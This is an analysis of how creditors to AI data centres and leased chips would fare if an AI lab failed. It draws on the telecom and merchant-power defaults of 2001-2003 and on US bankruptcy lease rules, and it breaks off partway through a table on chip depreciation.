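Investment in information technology rose from 3% of US GDP in 1995 to nearly 5% at its peak, according to Ahamed (2026), as companies built the fibre-optic networks behind the modern internet. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Chancellor says companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing used this mistaken figure to justify enormous spending.

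Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows more than twelvefold in a year and nearly 2,000-fold in three years. If traffic doubled only once a year, it would still grow eightfold in three years, but a network built for the forecast would be using about 0.4% of its capacity. For several years after the bust, much of the fibre was "dark", meaning it carried no traffic.

Telecom and other communications companies defaulted on more than $80 billion of US junk bonds in 2001 and 2002. Altman and Bana (2003), in *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds*, count $63.6 billion of defaults across all industries in 2001 and $96.9 billion in 2002, or 12.8% of the market in 2002. Communications companies accounted for 52% of the 2002 total and about the same share in 2001. In Europe, about 40% of all junk bonds by value defaulted in 2002, and well over nine-tenths of those defaults were in telecoms.

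WorldCom alone defaulted on about $30 billion. Its bonds had been rated A- and lost their investment-grade rating only two months before the default. Investors who had bought them at 40 cents on the dollar a few months earlier, thinking they were cheap, were left with 12 to 14 cents. WorldCom had reported fraudulent earnings, but Altman and Bana believe it went bankrupt because it lost credibility and could no longer refinance its debt. Global Crossing also defaulted in 2002, including on bonds it had sold within the previous two years.

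These figures are prices soon after default, and creditors who waited could recover more. GlobalCapital's *MCI Sparks Market* put the final recovery on WorldCom's bank debt at about 36 cents on the dollar. That was still below Moody's long-term average recovery for defaulted bonds, which was roughly 40% according to Investment Executive's *Recovery rates for defaulted corporate bonds bounce back in 2003* (2003).

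Recoveries were low partly because so many companies failed at the same time. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (2010) explains that recoveries tend to fall when defaults peak, because the most likely buyers of the assets may also be short of money. In telecoms, a natural buyer for a bankrupt company's network was often another network company with its own debts.

How much lenders recovered also seems to have depended heavily on the kind of claim they held. Global Credit Data (2026), which collects loss records from banks, finds that lenders have recovered 81% on defaulted project loans in telecoms since 2000. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the project-loan figure covers a much longer period and measures what banks eventually got back. But timing alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. A bank that lends to one project usually has the first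 claim on its assets and income, whereas the buyer of an ordinary junk bond relies on the whole company.

The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets* notes that internet traffic still runs through fibre from the dotcom years. But this did little for the original lenders, because a new owner could buy the cables cheaply and profit from revenue that would never have covered the old debt. Suppose a network with $800 million of debt at 10% interest goes bankrupt, and a buyer pays $150 million for it. The old owner needed $80 million a year to pay interest, while the new owner needs only $15 million a year to earn a 10% return.

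### Power plants: a contract was only as good as the buyer

Independent power companies originally built plants under long-term contracts with utilities and industrial customers. As US states deregulated electricity in the late 1990s, these companies also began to build "merchant" plants, which sold power at market prices. Other plants had tolling agreements, under which a buyer pays a fixed fee for the plant's capacity, supplies the gas, and sells the electricity. A tolling agreement works much like a take-or-pay contract for compute.

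The buyer in many of these agreements was an energy trader such as Williams or Mirant. Traders were in a position similar to CoreWeave's today. They owed the plant's owner fixed payments, but their earnings depended partly on the price of electricity. When that price fell, the plant lost value and the trader became less able to make its payments, which is the wrong-way risk described earlier.

Electricity prices fell in 2001 and 2002 because companies had built too many plants and the weather was mild. Enron's bankruptcy then made lenders suspicious of the whole industry. Eight companies with large trading businesses lost 92% of their combined market value between January 2001 and January 2003, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Investment in power generation* (2020). IJGlobal's *Powering up*, a review of 2002, describes most traders' promises to buy power as "almost worthless".

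Ireland (2005), in *An Examination of Distress in the Electric Power Industry*, counts six power companies that defaulted with total liabilities of $42 billion, leaving out Enron and the Californian utility PG&E as special cases. Nearly every other independent producer was in distress. Ireland puts much of the blame on rating agencies that did not adjust as the business became riskier. Calpine's liabilities, for example, were about 85% of its assets both in 1998, when it had contracts for virtually all of its capacity, and in 2001, when 35% of its capacity had no contract or hedge.

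Some contracts included rating triggers to protect lenders. These required a company to provide cash or another guarantee if its credit rating fell. Documents from 2002 at the Public Utility Commission of Texas describe one in Mirant's tolling agreement for Perryville, a plant in Louisiana. If Mirant lost its rating, it had to provide support worth 125% of the plant's senior debt. Such a clause protects a lender only if the company can still find the money. When agencies downgraded NRG Energy to junk in July 2002, its creditors were entitled to about $1 billion of collateral, which NRG never posted. It missed interest payments in September and filed for bankruptcy in May 2003.

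#### Which lenders got their money back?

Lenders to power plants had very different results, even when they had lent to parts of the same company.

| Lender | Who was supposed to pay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unsecured creditors of NRG | The parent company, from what its plants could pass up to it | Recovered about 50% |
| Bondholders of NRG's Northeast and South Central subsidiaries | The subsidiaries that owned the plants | Repaid in full |
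| Senior lenders to Perryville | Mirant, under its tolling agreement | Repaid in full after Mirant failed |
| Bondholders of AES's Red Oak and Ironwood plants | Williams, under tolling agreements | Downgraded in 2002 |
| Lenders to three InterGen plants | Whoever bought power at market prices | InterGen considered handing them the plants |

The figure for NRG's unsecured creditors comes from Ireland, and the figure for the subsidiaries' bonds comes from ElevenFlo's *NRG confirms dual-track restructuring after Chapter 11 filing*. NRG Energy (2003) said that its bankruptcy had eliminated more than $6 billion of corporate debt and other claims, while about $4.4 billion of project-level debt remained. The project lenders had a direct claim on companies that owned plants, whereas the parent's creditors received what was left, plus a contribution from NRG's owner, Xcel.

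The Perryville lenders had a contract with a weak buyer, but the sale of the plant repaid them. After Mirant failed, the company that owned the plant filed for bankruptcy in January 2004. In June 2005 it sold the 718-megawatt plant to a utility, Entergy Louisiana, for about $162 million and used $131 million of that to repay all principal and interest on the senior loan, according to its parent company, Cleco (2005). The lenders would still have been repaid in full if the price had been 19% lower.

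InterGen's lenders had a much smaller cushion. GlobalCapital's *InterGen Eyes Transferring Three U.S. Plants To Lenders* describes plants with a combined 3,236 megawatts and $1.5 billion of debt. That is about $464 of debt per kilowatt, compared with $182 at Perryville. At Perryville's sale price per kilowatt, InterGen's plants would have raised around $730 million, less than half of what the lenders were owed, so finding a buyer would not have been enough to repay them in full. The plants may have been worth more than that.

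Lenders generally did better when the projects they funded had strong buyers. In the middle of the bust, a pipeline to California with very secure shipping contracts borrowed $875 million. A merchant plant in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, also got a loan, because it had a five-year tolling agreement to support four-year debt. PFI's *PF distress rates down* (2025) reports that power plants with contracts have had significantly lower rates of distress and default than other sectors that Fitch has rated since 2004.

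A strong contract can't remove every risk. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Annual Global Project Finance Default and Recovery Study, 1980-2014* (2016) attributes about 32% of defaults on rated projects to market or commodity prices and volumes, and 18% to the failure of a counterparty, such as the buyer. A bankrupt buyer may also try to cancel its contract. When NRG and Mirant tried to, courts disagreed about whether the energy regulator or the bankruptcy judge should decide, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Power Contracts and Bankrupt Generators*.

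Lenders to unfinished plants could also protect themselves by stopping lending. Enron had guaranteed the contractor's work in a $1.6 billion power-plant financing. The Oil & Gas Journal reported that when Enron failed, the lenders stopped releasing money until the developer, TECO, agreed to replace Enron as guarantor. The lenders behind Anthropic's first leased chips also release their money in stages, so they have a similar advantage.

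#### Patience helped

Many power companies' debts recovered their value within a few years. AES's bonds fell to about 30 cents on the dollar in 2002 but were back at or above face value by 2005. The company never defaulted, and it survived by selling assets and persuading lenders to accept later repayment. Mirant's bonds traded at 110 to 122 cents on the dollar after its bankruptcy, partly because investors hoped for a takeover, according to Euromoney's *Mirant Bonds Jump As Consolidation Sweeps Sector*.

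These recoveries depended on assets that stayed useful through years of low earnings. A gas-fired plant that earned little in 2002 could still be valuable in 2005. But investors who sold near the bottom, perhaps because their funds could not hold such low-rated debt, did not benefit.

### How do today's data centres compare?

The two busts suggest that a creditor's recovery depends on who has to pay and for how long, how quickly the asset loses value, and whether anyone else wants it. It also depends on how much debt is secured on each asset, as Perryville's lenders found.

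Today's creditors rely on financially stronger companies than the telecom bondholders did. Most of the hyperscalers could pay their debts even without revenue from the labs. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), which compares the AI boom with the telecom boom, finds that operating cash flow funds most of the spending, though that share is falling as the hyperscalers borrow more. For sites that depend on CoreWeave and have no guarantor, Red Oak and Ironwood are probably a better guide than the California pipeline.

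The contract lengths are mostly encouraging, because many data-centre leases will outlast the bonds, as Bethlehem's tolling agreement outlasted its loan. But the owners of most junk-rated sites will still have to refinance. WorldCom and NRG ran out of money when nobody would refinance them, and the same could happen to a developer whose bond matures in a year like 2002.

Chips are worse collateral than fibre or power plants. The spot rent of an Nvidia H100 fell by more than half in two years without a general collapse in demand. *The Capex Cycle* also finds that expensive, short-lived equipment makes up a larger share of the cost today than in the fibre boom. A lender who seizes a three-year-old chip can't wait another three years for the market to recover, as Mirant's creditors did. Lenders with a claim on a building and its power connection are in a better position, because a new tenant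 can install newer chips.

One advantage of short-lived chips is that a glut of them should clear faster. If the industry had 25% more computing capacity than customers wanted and nobody bought new chips, the excess would disappear in about a year, assuming that a tenth of the old chips retired and demand grew by 15% in that year. A glut of buildings would last much longer, as it did with telecoms fibre, which stayed in the ground however little traffic it carried.

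Another buyer for a data centre would be easy to find at present, because compute is scarce. Perryville's lenders needed only one utility with enough money, and a data centre's lenders could similarly rely on a single hyperscaler. But if several tenants failed together, the hyperscalers might have spare capacity. Repayment would then depend heavily on how much had been borrowed. Core Scientific borrowed less than half as much per megawatt as Digital Drive's developers, so a sale at a depressed price would be much more likely to repay its lenders.

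Creditors who follow Chancellor's advice to watch supply have reason to be cautious. In early November 2026, roughly 3,600 megawatts of data-centre capacity financed by the junk bonds in Morgan Stanley's tracker had yet to reach the market. Much of it will open two or three years before the bonds mature in 2031, leaving time for rents to fall before the owners have to refinance.

State-level pauses on construction could reduce that supply. They would hurt lenders to unfinished sites but might help lenders to finished ones, just as strict building rules in Britain and Australia helped protect the value of existing homes.

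## When would creditors be repaid although the lab fails?

After Mirant failed, lenders to the Perryville power plant were repaid in full because a utility wanted the plant. A data centre's creditors could be repaid after a lab fails if a guarantor pays, if another company rents the space, if the lab or its buyer keeps the lease, or if businesses go on using AI at prices too low for any lab to profit. The last three depend on how much demand for compute remains after the lab fails.

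Two of the five kinds of debt hardly need such a rescue, because a hyperscaler must repay its corporate bonds and an investment-grade tenant must pay its rent whichever lab fails. Oracle, however, would be less likely to meet its obligations without OpenAI. The scenarios matter most to holders of bonds for projects with weaker tenants and to lenders whose loans are secured by chips.

### Can a lab fail while demand for compute grows?

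A lab can run out of money in a growing market if it has promised to buy too much compute. Anthropic's revenue must grow about 49% a year to keep compute at its present share of revenue. If it grew much more slowly, the company might eventually fail even though its customers were using more AI. Unpopular models, a lawsuit or a failed funding round could also cause one lab to fail while its rivals were short of chips.

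But the rivals might not need all the compute the failed lab gave up. A lab might use 4 gigawatts, half to serve customers and half to train new models. If all its customers moved to rivals whose models ran equally efficiently, the rivals would need 2 more gigawatts. The other 2 would be spare until demand grew or the rivals expanded their own training.

A more serious objection is that the failure of a lab as large as OpenAI or Anthropic would probably mean that demand was weak across the industry, so landlords could struggle to find replacement tenants. Capacity could be idle even if demand were still growing. If the industry's capacity was fully used, then grew by 40% in a year while usage grew by only 20%, about 14% of it would be idle. Fibre-optic cable similarly lay unused after 2002 while internet traffic kept growing. How much this would reduce creditors' chances of recovering their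 money depends on why they expected to recover it.

### Scenario 1: the guarantor pays or takes over the lease

Creditors can be repaid after the lab fails only if the building is finished, the lease has begun, and a guarantor can pay. At Lake Mariner, Google would then take over Fluidstack's lease or fund a termination payment. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026), Google's obligation also applies if Fluidstack becomes insolvent, so bondholders may not have to wait for Fluidstack to miss a payment.

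Bondholders would probably do well if Google took over the lease, because an investment-grade tenant would replace Fluidstack, a weak tenant with a backstop. The notes would still mature in 2030, before the lease ends, but a new lender would then be lending against Google's rent. Google would have good reason to take over the lease if it was short of space.

If Google preferred to leave, a termination payment would return some or all of the principal early. Repayment at face value would bring a gain to an investor who had bought the notes at 92 cents on the dollar and a small loss to one who had paid 103 cents.

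The guarantor might also dispute that it owed anything. Quinn Emanuel expect litigation over guarantees and similar promises that fail to take effect when lenders need them. A guarantor could argue, for example, that the building never met its specifications and so the lease never began. Lake Mariner's SPV would have to pay its interest from other funds while a court decided.

The objection about weak demand matters least here, because Google owes the money whether or not anyone wants the building. If demand were weak, Google would be more likely to pay to leave than to take the space. Weak demand would be more dangerous for lenders who rely on Broadcom, because of the wrong-way risk described earlier. In this scenario, the safe debts are the senior chip debt that Broadcom supports and, once the building is open, project bonds with a backstop. Repayment of the junior chip debt depends on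 what the racks are worth.

### Scenario 2: another company rents the space

Without a guarantor, the owner needs a new tenant before the reserve runs out, at a rent that covers the debt. Compute Law Blog's *Distressed AI data centers and bankruptcy* cites figures from the property firm JLL that show space was scarce in mid-2025. Only 2.3% of North American data-centre capacity was vacant, and tenants had already leased 73% of the capacity under construction. Those figures are well over a year old, so recent deals and rents are a better guide.

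A new tenant at a finished site gets a large power connection, completed grid work and permits without waiting, while a new developer can't quickly obtain these. Epoch AI point out that an empty parcel of land is no substitute for a site that has them.

#### Companies that took capacity others gave up

The best-known case is Monarch, a campus that Nscale plans to build in West Virginia. Capelouto (2026) reports in *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* that Microsoft withdrew from talks in the summer of 2026 while reviewing its data centres and its share of on-site power generation. Google was also in talks, but didn't sign after reviewing its computing needs and capital spending. Anthropic then agreed to pay $45 billion for the first building, which will have 460 megawatts.

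Monarch is weaker evidence than it seems that creditors could find a new tenant if a lab failed. Microsoft had only a non-binding letter of intent, according to Forkast, so Anthropic did not replace a tenant that had been paying rent, and the building doesn't exist yet. Monarch is also a case of a lab taking space that two hyperscalers had declined, but after a lab's failure bondholders would need a hyperscaler or another lab to take over its space.

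The planned expansion of the Abilene campus in Texas is closer to what creditors would need. Oracle and OpenAI dropped the expansion in March after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Meta considered leasing the site from its developer, Crusoe, and Nvidia helped arrange the talks. Within three weeks, Microsoft had taken on the project, according to O'Brien's *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (2026).

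Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that the site will have 672 megawatts for computing equipment by late 2027, at a capital cost of $25.5 billion. OpenAI's change of plan left the developer with a stronger customer. But this happened while the site was unfinished, several companies were competing for space, and OpenAI was still in business.

A finished data centre that doesn't suit one AI company can still be very valuable to another. The best example is Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceX. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble with mismatched chips and slow communication when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic instead, for $1.25 billion a month.

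The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns that converting an AI data centre to ordinary cloud computing is expensive because its cooling, power and layout are specialised. Another AI company would need fewer changes, though a building designed for TPUs might still need new cooling or wiring for Nvidia's racks. If the work cost $1 million per megawatt, a 400-megawatt site would need $400 million before it earned any new rent.

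#### What are chips renting for?

Chip rents were high in late November 2026 but had fallen from their peaks. The price provider Ornn put the hourly rent of an Nvidia B200 at $9.07, down 8.8% from its peak on November 8. The older H200 rented for $6.53, down 16% from its peak on November 11, and the newer B300 for $10.87, down 24% from mid-October. These figures appear in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a post by SpaceX资讯 (2026) on a Chinese investors' forum.

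EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that B200, H100 and H200 rents rose in the week to November 28, so the fall was not uniform. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. The cut removed the premium small customers had been paying because chips were scarce.

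Elon Musk said that deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an interest in saying so because he is trying to rent out such clusters, but if he is right, the owners of large AI sites are in a better position than the falling prices suggest.

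If a lab failed, its creditors would need new customers for the chips it had rented, and SpaceX is already looking for some for one cluster. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX began offering them to other customers for early 2027 at around $5 per chip per hour, 23% below the market rent. If every chip were rented all year, that discount would cost SpaceX about $670 million.

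A discount of that size could use up a lender's whole safety margin. If rent on the chips had covered the debt payments 1.3 times, a 23% cut would reduce the ratio to 1.0, even before counting any time the chips had no tenant. The discount occurred during a shortage, when a healthy lab was returning old equipment.

A much larger test may come in 2027. Anthropic's executives told analysts in November that the company's computing agreement with SpaceX would not continue beyond mid-2027, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). Musk disputes this, saying that Anthropic will very probably want more compute and that Google, which already pays SpaceX $920 million a month, wants more too. If Anthropic leaves, SpaceX will need new customers for capacity that brings in $3.1 billion a month.

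#### Which buildings could survive a lower rent?

Building owners who borrowed less can cut the rent further. The next table shows the monthly rent per kilowatt that four borrowers would need to collect to cover 9% interest on the debts described earlier, before running costs or repayment of principal.

| Borrower or site | Debt per megawatt | Monthly rent needed per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | $5.6 million | $42 |
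| Lake Mariner | $8.5 million | $64 |
| Meridian | $13.3 million | $100 |
| Digital Drive | $14.5 million | $109 |

CREFC's typical range for large buildings is $100 to $150. At $100, Core Scientific and Lake Mariner could cover their interest comfortably, Meridian could only just cover it, and Digital Drive would fall short. So a project bond without a backstop can be safe in this scenario if the building is finished and the debt is small. Debt secured on chips is less safe because the chips lose value every month they are without a customer.

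The objection is strongest here, because companies that creditors might count on as replacement tenants have been reducing their own plans. Microsoft and Google passed on Monarch during a shortage, partly for reasons that would be more pressing in a downturn. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026) reports that Microsoft has also been turning off computing capacity it rented from Oracle, after declining to renew the contract. Compute Law Blog adds that the likely buyers of a distressed data centre are a few hyperscalers, which can afford to wait for the price to fall.

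Re-letting therefore protects creditors well when a lab fails because customers prefer its rivals, but not when the industry has built too much, unless the data centre's owner has very little debt.

### How does US bankruptcy law treat a lease?

A company that files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy keeps operating while it works out how to pay its creditors. Section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets it keep or reject each lease, with the court's approval. It has 120 days to decide on a building lease, and the court can add 90. A clause that ends the lease merely because the tenant has gone bankrupt is generally unenforceable.

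The tenant must go on paying rent while it decides whether to keep the lease, although the court can let it postpone payments due in the first 60 days. To keep the lease, it must make up the missed rent and show that it will be able to pay in future. It must also accept the whole lease, so it can't keep the building and cut the rent unless the landlord agrees.

If the tenant rejects the lease, the landlord gets the building back and has a claim for the lost rent. That claim is normally unsecured, and section 502(b)(6) limits its size:

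**Capped claim = unpaid rent + future rent for one year or 15% of the remaining term, whichever is longer, up to three years**

The table shows how much this matters for Anthropic's lease in Hawesville, Kentucky, which Reuters values at about $19 billion over 20 years. It assumes level rent of $950 million a year, no overdue rent, and a bankruptcy in which unsecured creditors receive 20 cents on the dollar.

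| Years left on the lease | Rent still to come | Capped claim | Landlord receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $19.0 billion | $2.85 billion (three years' rent) | $570 million |
| 10 | $9.5 billion | $1.43 billion (a year and a half) | $285 million |
| 5 | $4.75 billion | $950 million (one year) | $190 million |

Three months of unpaid rent would add about $238 million to the claim. If the rent rose by 3% a year instead of staying level, the first three years' rent would be about $2.2 billion, so the cap would be lower at the start.

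The cap does little harm to a landlord that quickly finds another tenant at the same rent, because that landlord has lost little. But suppose the Hawesville building stood empty for a year and then earned $150 a month per kilowatt instead of the $197 Anthropic agreed to pay. The landlord would lose about $5.3 billion over the 20 years. The cap would still limit its claim to $2.85 billion, and the $570 million it received would cover about 11% of the loss.

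The cap applies to a termination fee in the lease, because the fee is part of the landlord's claim for the lost lease. A cash deposit helps the landlord get paid, but it normally counts towards the capped amount. Courts have disagreed about whether some letters of credit, under which a bank pays the landlord, count towards it too.

#### Does the cap help a solvent guarantor?

A solvent guarantor generally can't use the tenant's cap to reduce what it owes, because the cap limits claims against the bankrupt tenant and the guarantor made a separate promise. In the example, the landlord could demand the whole $5.3 billion from the guarantor, unless the guarantee itself set a lower limit. If the guarantor then sought repayment from the lab, the cap would limit that claim too.

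The unnamed "investment-grade credit" behind the Hawesville lease is therefore very important to its lenders, because a guarantee of the full rent could be worth several times as much as the claim against Anthropic. But if the guarantor were also bankrupt, most courts would apply the cap to the claim against it too.

#### Are leases of chips different?

The cap applies only to leases of real property (land and buildings). The owner of leased chips can claim its full loss, after allowing for what it could earn by renting or selling them elsewhere. At 20 cents on the dollar, a chip owner with a $5.3 billion loss would receive $1.06 billion, nearly twice as much as the landlord. Cloud contracts should fall outside the cap too, though the parties could dispute in court whether it covers a contract that combines a dedicated building with computing services.

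The timetable is also looser, because a company in Chapter 11 can usually wait until the court approves its reorganisation plan before deciding whether to keep a lease on chips, unless the court orders it to decide sooner. It generally has to start meeting its obligations under the lease after 60 days. Because chips lose value quickly, a delay of several months is costly for lenders.

A court might also decide that a chip lease was really a loan. The lab could then keep the chips under a plan that paid the lessor the chips' current value and treated the rest of the debt as an unsecured claim. Courts haven't tested these rules much in AI cases. Compute Law Blog found that no major company whose main business was AI data centres had filed for Chapter 11 by May 2026.

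### Scenario 3: the lab or its buyer keeps the lease

This scenario requires the lab to have enough customers to justify keeping the site and enough cash to pay for it. Customers who pay by use could leave a bankrupt lab immediately, so it would have to convince them that its service would continue. If they stayed, bankruptcy might help the lab by cutting its compute bill.

If Anthropic went bankrupt, a court could let it reject its firm contracts with Google and Amazon, which would leave each supplier with an unsecured claim. Anthropic would keep the compute it could use profitably and drop the rest.

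A reorganised Anthropic with its present customers might want to keep only a third of its compute contracts by value. If it kept its compute spending at 58% of present revenue, it would spend about $39 billion a year, whereas its commitments could average $117 billion a year from October 2027. The owners of cheap, efficient sites that were already open would have the best chance of keeping their contracts.

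Landlords would also face pressure to cut the rent. If Anthropic offered $150 per kilowatt to stay in Hawesville, the landlord would receive about $722 million a year instead of $950 million. If the landlord refused, it could go months without rent, have to pay for refitting and be left with a capped claim for the lost rent. Its lenders might prefer the lower rent if it still covered the interest.

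A lease becomes safer for the landlord once the lab has chosen to keep it in bankruptcy. If the lab kept the Hawesville lease and then rejected it later in the same bankruptcy, the landlord would have a priority claim for up to two years' rent, or $1.9 billion, which the lab would have to pay before paying its ordinary unsecured creditors.

A buyer could also take over a lease, even if the lease prohibited a transfer, if the buyer showed that it would pay. Bankruptcy law allows the lab to sell its assets free of most old claims, and Compute Law Blog says the process can take as little as 30 to 90 days. A hyperscaler might want the models, the customers and some of the data centres, and it would not have to take over the other leases.

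Most landlords would do better if a buyer acquired the lab's shares outside bankruptcy, because the lab would still owe rent on all its leases. But the buyer wouldn't automatically be liable for that rent, so lenders could rely on the buyer to pay it only if the buyer guaranteed it.

Most data-centre bonds depend on these decisions only indirectly, because the data centre's tenant is a cloud company. If OpenAI rejected its contract with CoreWeave, CoreWeave would still owe its landlords rent. The landlords' bondholders would need CoreWeave to survive or, if it went bankrupt, to keep the lease behind their bonds. Holders of backstopped bonds could also turn to the guarantor. Lenders with a claim on chips could expect full payment only if the lab kept the lease on its original terms.

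The objection holds for many of the leases in this scenario. A bankrupt tenant tends to keep a lease when the rent is below the market rate and reject it when the rent is above. Landlords therefore keep the tenant at the existing rent if demand is strong, but many of them lose the tenant or have to accept a lower rent if demand is weak.

### Scenario 4: labs earn nothing, but compute stays busy

Competition could push token prices down until the labs made no profit, while customers used enough extra tokens to keep every data centre needed. The labs' shareholders would suffer, but a lab that breaks even can still pay for its compute. If some labs failed, cloud companies could serve their customers with other models, including those that anyone can download and run.

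Something a little like this happened in November 2026, when businesses and other paying users bought 79% more tokens than in October and the average price fell by 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending grew by 8%, down from 40% in October, while chip rents rose. This is only one month, and the average price can fall when customers choose cheaper models as well as when sellers cut their prices.

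A lab can serve more tokens without using more compute, because engineers keep finding ways to get more tokens from each chip and smaller models need less computing per token. If a lab with $100 of revenue and $58 of compute costs cut its prices by 40% and its usage rose by 80%, its revenue would grow to $108. Its compute bill would depend on efficiency, as the next table shows for a lab that can adjust how much compute it rents and whose rent per chip stays the same.

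| Tokens from each chip | Compute bill | Left for all other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $104 | $4 |
| 50% higher | $70 | $38 |
| Doubled | $52 | $56 |

In the first row, the lab is in serious trouble but rents 80% more compute than before. In the last row, it has more money left over than it started with but needs about 10% less compute. Progress that saves the lab can therefore hurt its landlords, unless the cheaper tokens attract even more use.

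In the first row the lab also has almost no money left for staff. It might stop training new models, which would free up compute even while its customers were using more. If it kept training them, its shareholders or lenders would have to cover the losses, and they might stop doing so.

The objection about missing tenants is weak while total demand for compute is rising faster than supply. All five kinds of debt could then be safe, even if one of the labs went bankrupt. The weaker project bonds would still depend on their cloud tenants collecting enough rent, and bonds for unfinished sites would depend on the buildings opening. Lenders with old chips as collateral would be the most exposed, because a newer chip that produced many more tokens for the same electricity could make the old one hard to rent, even if demand for AI were high.

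## How could the chain of payments fail, and who would lose first?

A fall in AI spending would hurt the labs' shareholders within days but might take three years or more to reach a data centre's bondholders. A construction delay could cause a default much sooner, even if the labs were doing well. In both cases, lenders are in the weakest position if their tenant has little other income and no guarantor. A backstop protects lenders if the tenant stops paying rent, but not if the building opens late or nobody will refinance the bond.

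### Businesses cut their AI spending

Most of Anthropic's customers pay by use, so the lab would feel a cut almost immediately. Suppose its revenue fell by half and stayed there. The losses would spread roughly in this order:

| Time | What happens | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Days to weeks | Revenue falls and investors sell | The lab's shareholders, and anyone who has to sell a weak borrower's bonds |
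| Four to six months | Anthropic leaves the contracts it can cancel | SpaceX and other suppliers with flexible contracts |
| Two to four years | The lab runs out of cash | The remaining shareholders, Broadcom and the junior chip lenders |
| Up to seven months later | The bankrupt lab rejects leases it doesn't need | Cloud companies and direct landlords |
| About six months after that | The SPV's reserve runs out | Holders of project bonds without a backstop |

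The third step would take longest if Anthropic got out of its conditional and cancellable contracts. Suppliers with those contracts would take losses early, and the savings would help Anthropic keep paying Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

OpenAI would run out of money sooner. If it lost half its revenue, about $25 billion a year, its annual cash burn would rise from $45 billion to $70 billion. Its $130 billion would then last less than two years, even if its compute bills stopped rising.

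A long delay greatly helps a lender whose debt amortises. After three years of rent, the SPV behind Anthropic's first leased chips would have repaid $17 billion of its $30 billion of senior debt. After the same three years, holders of a bullet bond, which Digital Drive's appears to be, would have collected their interest but would still be owed most or all of the principal.

### Shareholders stop funding the labs

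This shock would hurt OpenAI, which depends on new money every year, much more than Anthropic. OpenAI would probably postpone new sites and ask suppliers for easier terms long before it ran out of cash, so its suppliers could lose revenue within months.

Oracle would be the most exposed supplier. If OpenAI paid it less than expected, Oracle's shareholders would lose first, because the company would have to sell more shares or shrink its plans. Its lenders would lose only if its older software business couldn't cover the rent and interest. That might take years, but the prices of Oracle's bonds and the Michigan notes would fall much sooner.

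Some of the labs' shareholders are also their suppliers, which makes the damage harder to contain. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises an International Monetary Fund (IMF) review of 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies funded each other. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue.

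Even if all $950 billion went towards those promises, customers or new investors would have to supply the other $450 billion. If one of the funded companies got into financial trouble, its backers would lose expected sales and the value of their investment at the same time. Lenders who had counted on the sales or the investment would face a greater risk of losing money.

### Lenders refuse to refinance

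In this case, the failure starts at the end of the chain, when a debt falls due. Bridge loans would fall due first because they last only months, followed by construction loans, which last three to five years. Lake Mariner's notes mature in 2030, and most of the junk-rated project bonds mature in 2031.

The developer's shareholders lose first, because they have to put in more money or give up the building. Bondholders may lose little if the tenant is still paying. Suppose nobody would refinance Digital Drive in September 2031, with eleven and a half years left on the lease, and its bondholders agreed to wait. To repay $1.1 billion over that time at the original 8.875% rate, the SPV would need about $155 million a year, or 79% of the rent. Assuming level rent and low running costs, the bondholders would be repaid in full but up to 11 years late.

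An insurer might hold the extended bond and wait for repayment, but a fund whose investors wanted their money back might have to sell it at a large discount.

The hyperscalers could also respond by building less. Brill expects them to have a $200 billion cash shortfall in 2027, which equals about a quarter of their expected 2026 spending on buildings and equipment, so they could cut back and still pay their existing bonds. Most of the cost would fall on their chip suppliers and on developers hoping for a hyperscaler tenant.

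### Power shortages or local opposition delay a site

A delay is the fastest way for a project bond to default while everyone further up the chain is still solvent. Digital Drive should open in March 2028. Suppose its SPV has set aside enough to pay interest until then and for six months afterwards. If the utility connected the power a year and a half late, the reserve would cover the September 2028 payment but not the one in March 2029.

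If a data centre were delayed, the developer would lose first, because it would put in more money to prevent a default. A parent company that had guaranteed completion would lose next, although some guarantees cover only building work and might not cover a delay caused by a missing substation. Bondholders would lose after that. A strong tenant or a backstop would not help much, because most tenants would not owe rent yet and a backstop like Google's at Lake Mariner starts with the lease.

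Local opposition could delay many sites at once. If a state paused construction, a developer might have to support several unfinished buildings, and it might be unable to rescue three SPVs even if it could easily rescue one. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) lists uncertainty over the pace of data-centre development among the causes of recent swings in asset prices.

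### Chips lose value faster than lenders are repaid

A fall in the value of leased chips does lenders no immediate harm if the lessee keeps paying, but the chips will sell for less if the lessee defaults. The danger is greatest about two years into a five-year lease, as the next table shows for Anthropic's first chip deal. The table assumes that all the racks start work at the same time, that the SPV repays its senior debt in equal yearly payments, and that the racks lose the same percentage of their value each year. A fall of about 35% a year matches the drop in the H100's spot rent between late 2023 and October 2025.

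| Anthropic defaults after | Senior debt left | Junior lenders receive, if racks lose 25% a year | Broadcom pays, if racks lose 35% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $24.7 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.7 billion |
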